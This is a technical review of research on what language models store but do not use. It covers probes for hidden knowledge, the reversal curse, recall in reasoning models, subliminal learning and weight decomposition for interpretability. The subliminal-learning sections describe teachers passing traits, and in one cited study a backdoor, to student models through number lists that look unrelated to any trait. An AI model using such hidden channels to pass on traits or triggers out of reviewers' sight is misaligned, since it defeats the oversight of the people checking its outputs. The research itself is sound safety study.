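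The probe could still have learned general signs of a correct answer. If the wrong answers in training were invented, the probe might only learn which answers the model assigns a high probability. If they came from questions the model can't answer, it might learn to recognise those questions instead of correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used questions that the model answers correctly, and took both the right and the wrong answer from the model itself. They did not test whether the other methods would have caused these problems.

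*Inside-Out* does not report two further controls that would help. The first is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, to see how well it does when the labels are unrelated to correctness. The second is to train it on activations from a network with random weights. Those activations carry information about the words in the question and answer, but no learned facts. In the Volvo example, both correct answers share a word with the question, and a probe could use that overlap without any information about buses.

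The comparison is also uneven because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled examples and the external scorers learned from none. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external scorer, but the experiment included only three. A scorer trained on output probabilities might close part of the gap.

### Decodable and used

Even if the probe reads a real trace of the fact, the model may not use that trace. The unconnected hidden unit in the discussion of effective information was an example. The same problem can arise when two units each hold a copy of a fact but only the first is connected to the output, because the probe may be reading the second.

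One can test for use by removing the signal and watching the output. If h is the vector of activations and w the direction the probe reads, replace h with

h − (w·h / w·w)·w

The probe's score is now the same for every input. In the example, removing the direction w = (0, 1) erases the second unit's copy of the fact and leaves the output unchanged. Removing w = (1, 0) erases the first unit's copy and changes the output. Any damage to the activations could change an answer, so one should compare the effect with that of removing a random direction of similar size. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the erased copy, because if both units were connected to the output, either could supply the fact after the other's copy was gone.

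When a model holds a fact but answers wrongly, removing the signal for that fact should change nothing, because the claim of hidden knowledge implies that the model isn't using it. Removing the signal is more informative on questions the model answers correctly. If accuracy falls much more than it does when a random direction is removed, the model normally uses the signal. Researchers can also strengthen the signal and see whether wrong answers become right. Gekhman and colleagues cite studies that steered models to correct answers on questions they had previously got wrong, but did not try strengthening or removing the signal found by their own probe. Their result therefore shows that the information can be decoded but leaves open whether the models use it.

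A probe's accurate ranking of candidate answers is better evidence that the weights store a fact than that the model "knows" it. The model computes its activations from the weights and the input, so if neither the input nor the probe's training gives the answer away, an accurate ranking must rely on information in the weights. If a probe fails on the activations from one question, the weights may still store the fact but supply it only for other questions.

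### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a clear case of language models holding facts they do not state. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving the date and city of birth, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

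With one biography per person and the facts always in the same order, the models learned the texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99 percent accuracy. But they answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model more than five times larger, trained for over twice as many passes through the texts, did no better. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6 percent.

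Allen-Zhu and Li found the reason by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a person's employer from the model's last-layer activations at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe was right about 2 percent of the time, hardly better than always guessing the most common employer, until the token just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. When the model had been trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right before the text had mentioned any of the six facts.

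When the facts always appear in the same order, a model can predict the employer from everything before it, such as the birth date, university and field of study together. A model that does this can't retrieve the employer from the name alone, which is all a question gives it. Shuffling the facts prevents this, because the employer sometimes comes first and the model has to link it to the name.

If we probed the activations only at the person's name, we would wrongly conclude that the model had not stored their employer. We would find the employer by giving the model the first part of the biography and letting it continue. Fine-tuning the model on questions about other people also failed to reveal the employer, so Deeb and Roger's test for unlearning, which works in a similar way, could also miss facts stored like this.

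The way a model stores one person's facts also depends on the other people in the training data. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their biographies had not changed.

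### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

Varied wording does not help with every kind of question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings that kept the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could give the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time. When the name came first, it could give the description from the name 50.0 percent of the time. When tested in the opposite order from training, it was right at most 0.1 percent of the time. After learning a fact with the name first and then reading the description, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

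GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. If the fact is in the prompt, GPT-4 can reverse it easily. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal often has to change the relation as well as the order, as when "Alice's husband is Bob" becomes "Bob's wife is Alice".

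Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the problem for a transformer with a single layer and fixed attention. In a simplified version with two people, the weights form a matrix whose columns are the person in the question and whose rows are the possible answers, both in the order Alice, Bob:

W = [ 0 x ; 1 0 ]

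The entry 1 in the matrix stores the fact that Alice's husband is Bob. To answer a question about Bob, the network uses the other column, where the entry for Alice is x. Gradient descent in this model tends toward a small sum of singular values, which is 1 + |x| here, so x stays at zero. Anyone who looks at the matrix can see from the 1 that Alice and Bob are paired, but the network doesn't use that entry to answer the question about Bob.

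Ma and colleagues then add statements with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These put a 1 in both remaining places:

W = [ 1 x ; 1 1 ]

The sum of singular values is now about 2.24 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, so training fills in the reverse link. A pretrained model with a billion weights answered up to 50 percent of the reverse questions correctly when its training data included such statements, and almost none when it didn't. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a remedy in which the model trains on every text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact.

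The outputs can also reveal the reverse fact. One can find Bob's wife by asking who each person's husband is until the model answers Bob. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer, can do something similar. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and trained it to reason about what it had learned. The model did not learn to reverse facts directly, but it did far better than chance by proposing candidates and checking each one. It still did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt, because its checks were often unreliable.

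### Recall in reasoning models

For the models of 2025, most facts of this kind seem to be stored but hard to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point. By this test, the employers in the biographies would also count as encoded. They counted a fact as known only if the model could usually answer four different questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11 to 12 percent with reasoning.

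The reversal curse has weakened but has not disappeared. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when asked in the original direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and have difficulty only in recalling it in reverse.

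That conclusion doesn't follow from the multiple-choice result alone. A model that sees the options can start from each one and use the forward link, just as someone could find Bob's wife by asking who Alice's husband is. The one-layer model of Ma and colleagues shows that a network can have a forward link without a reverse one. Real facts, unlike the invented ones, also often appear in both orders in the training data, which could explain why large models do so much better on them.

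Reasoning helps language models answer even simple questions that require no deduction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, the models gave at least one correct answer in 100 samples for more questions, in some cases nearly twice as many. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length gave an accuracy of 26.2 percent on one set of questions, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning.

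The content of the reasoning helped more. For the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", the model first listed the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts like these from the reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement from reasoning. The result also fits the biographies, where the model needed the surrounding facts to reach the employer. A model can supply its own cue by writing those facts down first, but a false one can mislead it. The model answered correctly less often when its reasoning contained a false statement, even among attempts at the same question.

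Current training may not teach language models to make full use of reasoning when they recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts but not their performance in mathematics, where they had already learned to reason well.

Further training can also make facts easier to recall without reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct short answers, then tested them on different facts. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30 to 46 percent on a set of common search questions, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same training questions left it at 29 percent. The original model could usually produce most of these facts at least once in 256 attempts, and training made the correct answer the most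 likely one.

The trained models also answered 6 to 13 percent of the questions for which 128 earlier samples had contained no correct answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of these facts were deeply suppressed. But an answer with a 1 percent chance of appearing in each sample would be absent from all 128 more than a quarter of the time, so some of the correct answers may have been rare rather than suppressed.

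## Traits passed from one model to another through unrelated outputs

In the cases so far, some of what a network had stored did not reach its outputs. Stored information can also reach the outputs in a form that nobody reading them would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a preference for owls to another model through lists of numbers.

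### Cats in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which is a form of distillation. Researchers use a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, to tell a chat model that it loves cats. They ask this model, the teacher, to continue a list such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. This copy, the student, never receives the teacher's system prompt. Finally, they ask the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings of the question.

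Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The model chose the cat in 3.1 percent of its answers before training and in 91.1 percent afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, chose it in 2.9 percent. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained the same model to choose the cat in 67.7 percent of its answers, averaged over six runs. They had another language model search the lists for hidden references to cats, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives or 99 97 116, the character codes for "cat".

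The effect is real, but it depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at an intermediate size of this correction and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9 percent when tested without one. The original model named it in 8.9 percent. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026) reached almost 100 percent with the 8-billion-weight version in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, using three times as many lists.

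Models can also pass on traits other than preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students became better at counting letters and acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. These results also depended on the exact set-up.

### A classifier that learns digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also built a small version of the experiment with an image classifier. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times. Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, and its training loss excludes the extra outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs, using only images of random noise.

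The student trained without digits, labels or any of the teacher's ten digit outputs, yet it classified 55 percent of real digits correctly on average. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, a student reached 75 percent when it started with the teacher's initial weights, but only 9.5 percent, no better than guessing, when it started with different ones.

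### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about one small training step. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both networks start, and let training change the teacher's weights by Δ. Let f(θ) be the network's outputs on the inputs chosen for the student, and J the matrix of their gradients with respect to the weights at θ₀. If Δ is small, the linearised network is a good approximation, so

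f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ

The student starts at θ₀ and minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. Its outputs differ from the teacher's by −JΔ, so the gradient of its loss is −JᵀJΔ. A gradient step of size η therefore changes its weights by

δ = η·JᵀJΔ

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its product with the teacher's change:

Δᵀδ = η·ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η·‖JΔ‖²

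Because a square is never negative, to this approximation the student moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change or at right angles to it, but never away from it, whatever the inputs are. If Δ was itself a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step can't raise that loss, even though the student isn't trained on the data used to compute it.

The inputs determine how far the student moves. Averaged over inputs, ‖JΔ‖² equals ΔᵀFΔ, which also gives the functional sample information of a training example. If Δ lies in the null space for the chosen inputs, the student learns nothing about Δ. Li and colleagues found that a student classifier learned more from noise images than from real digits. With Qwen, training on the cat teacher's random numbers led to 91 percent cat responses, while training on its answers to medical questions led to only 34 percent.

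A network with one hidden value, u·x, shows why the starting weights matter. It has a task output p·u·x and an extra output q·u·x, with p and q fixed at 1. Training on the task raises the teacher's u from 1 to 1.5, which also changes its extra output from x to 1.5x. A student that starts with the same weights can match that extra output only by raising u to 1.5, which also gives it the teacher's task output. If the student's q is fixed at 2 instead, its extra output starts at 2x, so it has to lower u from 1 to 0.75 to match 1.5x, and its task output moves away from the teacher's.

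The theorem covers a single step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora compared each of the student's gradients with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive in 78 percent of the steps. When they removed the component shared by the two gradients from each step, accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. Many settings of the weights can therefore reproduce those outputs, and gradient descent finds one that also classifies digits only because the shared start biases it slightly in that direction.

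The theorem does not directly cover most of the language-model experiments, because the teacher's preference in them comes from a prompt and its weights never change. Blank and colleagues suggest how it could still apply. They found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, which is equivalent to changing some biases. Students learned a similar vector, and removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. In the two models Hadley and Gultepe studied, however, training only such a vector on a prompted teacher's numbers did not reliably pass on the preference, so the prompt's effect there seems to be more complicated than adding a fixed vector.

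### A message that depends on its reader

The lists contain measurable information about the teacher. Blank and colleagues had the original Qwen model predict the cat teacher's numbers. Its loss was 0.727 nats per token without a system prompt and 0.141 nats lower with the cat prompt. That difference is the average evidence per token that the prompted model, rather than the unprompted one, wrote the numbers, though some of the difference may come from having any system prompt at all. Over a thousand tokens, it adds up to 141 nats, which is overwhelming evidence.

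But calculating it requires Qwen's weights. When a different model, OLMo, predicted Qwen's numbers, adding OLMo's own vectors for the same traits made its predictions worse. Having the right weights isn't enough either. Hadley and Gultepe recount that Cloud and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of the examples into a model's prompt, and it still couldn't identify the trait, but further training on the examples changes the model's answers. The need for matching weights also fits the finding that most of the unwanted ability doesn't transfer when an unlearned model is distilled into fresh weights, since the fresh student doesn't share the teacher's starting point.

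Once a student has the trait, researchers can read it from the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the change that training made to each student's weights points along the model's internal direction for each of 12,688 English words. The word for the trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The other six students all had cat-loving teachers, and for most of them "kitten" ranked first. With only 30 possible answers to rank, this method put the trait first for 25 students, while ranking by the probabilities of the students' own answers did so for at most 17.

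A student often picks up a vaguer trait than the one its teacher was told to have. Students of a teacher that hated cats named the cat as an animal they love in 39 percent of their answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a teacher that loved cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared the teacher's trait with 29 alternatives of the same type. In 75 percent of cases, at least one alternative gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the probability of green more than that of emerald.

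### Must both models start from the same weights?

In August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe wrote that the teacher and student must have the same starting weights. In their account, a prompt about owls changes the teacher's numbers through accidental connections in its weights, and those numbers move a student toward owls only if it has the same connections. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This supports the idea that accidental connections help transfer, but they tested only pairs with the same starting weights, so they inferred the requirement from their explanation.

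Blank and colleagues tested transfer between different models. Numbers from the Qwen2.5-7B that favored cats changed the rate of cat answers by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points in Qwen models of other sizes, compared with +65.7 points in the same model. They saw no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

In October, Tang, Anand and Paulo reported transfer in every combination they tried (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). They used small models that had not been trained to chat, mainly Pythia with 160 million weights and OLMo with a billion. They trained thousands of students under many settings and counted a student as successful if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. The gains in the table are medians over only the successful students.

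| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training texts | 37% | 2.5 |
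| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In the theorem, "initialisation" means the weights that teacher and student share just before they diverge, which for a language model are the weights after pretraining. Tang and colleagues use the word for the random weights before pretraining. Two Pythia models that began with the same random weights but read their training data in a different order have different weights by the time distillation starts. The theorem's condition therefore holds only in the two same-model rows. The theorem shows that a student that shares its teacher's starting weights cannot move in the wrong direction, but it doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

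The two studies also measure different things. Tang and colleagues tested whether any transfer exists by measuring the exact probability a model assigns to the animal's name after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". Their strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. Blank and colleagues counted sampled answers under one training recipe, where a gain of about one percentage point in a minority of runs would be easy to miss. They also compared the students with the model before number training, rather than with students trained on neutral numbers. Training on OLMo's numbers cut Qwen's rate of dog answers from 10.1 to 5.2 percent even though the teacher had a preference for dogs, so number training may itself lower such rates and hide a small transfer.

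The October results show that some transfer doesn't need shared weights. For number lists, though, transfer was much weaker and less reliable without shared weights, and the large effects in chat models have so far come from teachers and students with the same starting weights. These limits may not apply to ordinary text. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), recent work found transfer between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

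In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these include the probabilities of animal names, so the outputs were not really unrelated to the trait. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names greatly reduced transfer within one model. In a similar test from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia, almost no transfer remained.

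### The tokens that carry the signal

At most positions in a list, a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same token, so that token is no evidence of which teacher wrote it. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues call the rare positions where such teachers would differ divergence tokens. Amjith and colleagues report that transfer mostly disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the student's loss. Zur, Ying and colleagues had earlier proposed that certain numbers are tied to certain animals inside the model, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer still occurred without such numbers, so these ties can't be the whole explanation.

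The signal seems to lie in either the choice of numbers or their order, depending on the model. Shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Tang and colleagues drew every number at random, matching only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. Students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the usual preference from these lists in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

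Those percentages are for teachers and students of the same model. If different models link some numbers to the same animals, perhaps because they learned from similar text, number frequencies alone could pass a weak preference between models that share no weights. Training OLMo students on artificial lists made from a Pythia teacher's number frequencies would test this.

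## Explaining a network by splitting its weights into parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internals compute its outputs. It often makes sense to study the weights because, together with the input, they determine everything the network does. But if part of what they hold goes unused, an explanation that covers every weight will describe things the network never does. An explanation that covers only what matters on a sample of inputs may omit something the network uses on other inputs. Several recent methods split the weights into simpler parts and test what the network can do without some of them.

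### Sorting the parts by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sort the parts by how sharply the loss curves when they change. A weight matrix W multiplies the activations a that enter it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. If we move W slightly in the direction uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1, the slope of the loss on one input is (u·g)(v·a). The Fisher curvature in that direction is the average of the squared slope over inputs:

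average of (u·g)²·(v·a)²

Computing this for every direction is not feasible. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. An approximation called K-FAC treats the two factors as independent and multiplies their averages:

(average of (u·g)²) × (average of (v·a)²)

That takes only two matrices of a million entries each: A, the average of aaᵀ, and G, the average of ggᵀ. If vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, the estimated curvature in the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ is λᵢμⱼ. The weight matrix then splits into

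W = Σ Cᵢⱼ·uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each part takes the component of the activations along vⱼ and outputs a multiple of uᵢ. Merullo and colleagues ranked the parts by curvature, kept enough of the highest to account for a chosen share of the total, and deleted the rest. They estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text, without marking which passages the model had memorised.

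### What the flat parts were doing

Their main test used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They edited three of its 32 layers, changing two matrices in each layer's MLP block (the part of a transformer that processes each token on its own), and kept 60 percent of the curvature. Because the deleted parts are the flattest, they make up at least 40 percent of all the parts in those matrices and probably far more. These are the scores before and after the edit, in percent:

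| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Completing famous quotations word for word | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia questions with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Logic puzzles with "and", "or" and "not" | 76.4 | 81.2 |

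The loss on other text rose by about 0.18 nats per token. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues used an older method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. It did nearly as well on the training passages, leaving 6 percent, but the model could still complete 60 percent of the quotations, which were not among those examples. The older method did much less damage to trivia (76.6 percent) and mathematics (61.0 percent).

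The damage to the model's mathematics was mostly in calculation. In one problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and wrote 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on a set of multi-step sums fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent, while its score on computer science questions hardly changed. Its recall of rarer facts seems to have declined most. It could still name countries' largest cities about as well as before, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent in relative terms.

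Merullo and colleagues do not know why the edit harms arithmetic so much. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may have a precise procedure that little else depends on. The edit would do harm in either case, because it removes the parts of the weights that only a few inputs use.

They also trained image classifiers with 86 million weights on ImageNet, with random labels on 10 percent of the training images. After they edited the first and last layers, a classifier reproduced 3.5 percent of the wrong labels, down from 81.6 percent. It gave the true label for 66.5 percent of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5 percent, although it had never seen those images with their true labels in training. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. So the classifier already had most of what it needed to recognise the mislabelled images before the edit. Similarly, Liu and Lu's networks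 contained a rule for addition that their ordinary outputs mostly did not show.

The memorised material is not necessarily gone. When Merullo and colleagues changed where a memorised passage began in the prompt, the language model recited 13.3 tokens on average instead of 6.6. They also expect further training to bring back some of the material, as it does after unlearning.

### Flat on average, sharp for a few inputs

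Deleting the flat parts destroyed nearly all the recitation. This seems to conflict with measuring information by adding noise to the weights, since by that measure a flat direction holds little information.

This happens because the curvature is an average over inputs. Suppose that for a shared part of a matrix, (u·g)² and (v·a)² are both 1 on every input. For another part, which helps to recite a single passage, both are 10 on one input in a thousand and zero on all others. On that input, the second part's curvature is 10 × 10 = 100, a hundred times that of the shared part. Averaged over all inputs, it is only 0.1, a tenth of the shared part's. K-FAC gives an even lower estimate, 0.0001, because it multiplies the averages of the two factors, 0.01 each, and so doesn't account for both being large on the same input.

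Averaging curvature across inputs dilutes the directions for individual passages. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling out, which is less accurate because no input can contribute negative curvature. A memorised passage also adds little curvature itself if the model predicts it confidently. K-FAC draws the labels for its gradients from the model's own predictions, so when the model gives the next word a probability of 99.9 percent, the gradient is almost always close to zero. Deleting a part of the weights can still ruin the recitation, because curvature describes the effect of small changes and deletion is a large one.

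So a low reading on the noise measure means a direction matters little for the average input. The measure doesn't distinguish a direction needed for one passage in a million from one needed for no input, such as w₂ in the network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ when x₂ is always zero. Deleting the direction and checking whether the outputs change can distinguish them, if the test includes the passage that depends on it.

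The separation between memorised and ordinary text is also far from complete, because both activate flat and sharp directions, to somewhat different degrees. At the input to one layer of OLMo-2 7B, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23 percent more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26 percent more strongly than memorised passages did.

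### Components that add up to the network

Parameter decomposition trains the parts so that each input needs as few of them as possible, whereas the curvature method computes them with a formula and then examines what they do. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced parameter decomposition with three requirements. The parts must add up to the network's weights. A small number of them must be enough to reproduce the output on any given input. Each part must also be simple, which roughly means that it involves few directions in few layers. For instance, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, there should be one part, possibly spread over many layers, that we can delete and affect only the inputs where the network uses that fact.

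Braun and colleagues tested the method on networks small enough that they knew the correct answer. One network squeezes five numbers, most of them usually zero, into two hidden values and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has five columns, and each column has an effect only when its number isn't zero, so the five columns are the natural components. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can't find them, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two parts. The new method recovered all five directions almost exactly, though the components came out about a tenth too small. In another network, 50 hidden units compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), so each unit has to help compute several of them. The method still found a component for each function.

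The method was impractical for larger networks because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. It was also very sensitive to its settings, especially the number of components allowed per input, which nobody knows in advance for a real network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced both problems. They split each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ and trained a function that predicts, for each input, how much each piece matters, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training they multiply every piece by

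m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength at all. The network's output must stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the values of g low. The pieces for the five-number network now had the right size to within about 1 percent.

The new method also gave a different result from the old one on the network that computes 100 functions. The old method had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, while the new one found a single block of 50 pieces that the network always uses together. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong and came from a badly chosen setting. If so, components can add up to the weights and look sensible without being the ones the network uses, even in a network with only 50 hidden units.

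### From toy networks to language models

A decomposition could satisfy most of these requirements without revealing anything about how the network works. It could have one component for each training input that reproduces the network's output on that input alone, plus another component that makes them all sum to the weights. This would be a lookup table. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why the output must be preserved whichever combination of unneeded components is removed, not only when all of them are removed together. If only some were removed, the lookup table's remaining components would interfere with one another. Random sampling seldom finds the worst combinations, so the 2026 method also searches for the one that changes the output most.

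They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, the largest network anyone had decomposed as a whole in this way. Of the 38,912 pieces allowed for the model's 24 matrices, about 10,000 were ever needed, with an average of 205 needed for each token. The loss was 2.71 nats per token for the original model, 2.72 with all the pieces at full strength, and 2.99 with each piece scaled down to its predicted importance. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after 9 percent of its training.

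The search for bad combinations also found sets of supposedly unneeded pieces that can severely distort the output, which shows that the decomposition is incomplete. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be unreasonable, because a thorough search can add up tiny amounts of interference from many idle pieces. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

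How simple an explanation looks also depends on how strictly it is tested. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket. Fourteen pieces of the weights are enough for this prediction if all the others are scaled down to their predicted importance. If the others can be restored in whichever combination most harms the prediction, the fourteen fail completely, and the explanation that passes this test is far more complicated.

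Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since decomposed single matrices from much larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B, and all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. They tie each piece to a recognisable pattern in the model's activations and train the pieces to reproduce their own matrix's output rather than the whole model's. In one test, a language model was shown five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and had to pick the odd one out. For pieces of Qwen, it succeeded 57 percent of the time with the new method and 22 percent with the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

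This comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because the older one was designed to decompose a whole network but here had to decompose one matrix at a time. Pieces can also score well on the test by being easy to recognise, even if they don't fully account for the weights. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the pieces add up to the weights because it did not reliably improve their scores.

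### Where the unused weights go

If we split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, the components must include even the weights that the network doesn't use. For example, suppose we decompose the network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (1, 10), using a sample in which x₂ is always zero. The network's output on this sample is x₁. We would like to get a component (1, 0), which is needed to compute that output, and a component (0, 10), which isn't.

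The method of Braun and colleagues favours this answer because it penalises the size of the components in use. They write that components will leave out directions that no activations reach or that have no effect on the output. The two later methods of Bushnaq and colleagues have no such penalty, so they rate the single piece (1, 10) exactly as highly as the split. That piece equals the weights, reproduces every output and counts as one needed piece. Anyone interpreting it would conclude that the network weights x₂ ten times as heavily as x₁, although x₂ played no part in any output on the sample.

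The 2026 method also has a remainder for each matrix, which is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its pieces. By definition, the remainder is not needed for any input, and training keeps it small. Leaving out all the remainders raised the language model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. That average increase of 0.01 nats per token could come from an increase of 10 nats on one token in a thousand, so a remainder could in principle hold something that matters for a few rare passages.

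Other methods do not have to account for the unused weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one, called Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, that reconstructs gradients instead of weights. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to w₂ is x₂, which is zero, so this method would miss w₂. The method of Cao and colleagues only requires the pieces to give the right result on the sample, and the weights (1, 0), (1, 10) and (1, −7) all do. Its explanation could therefore include a weight that the network doesn't have.

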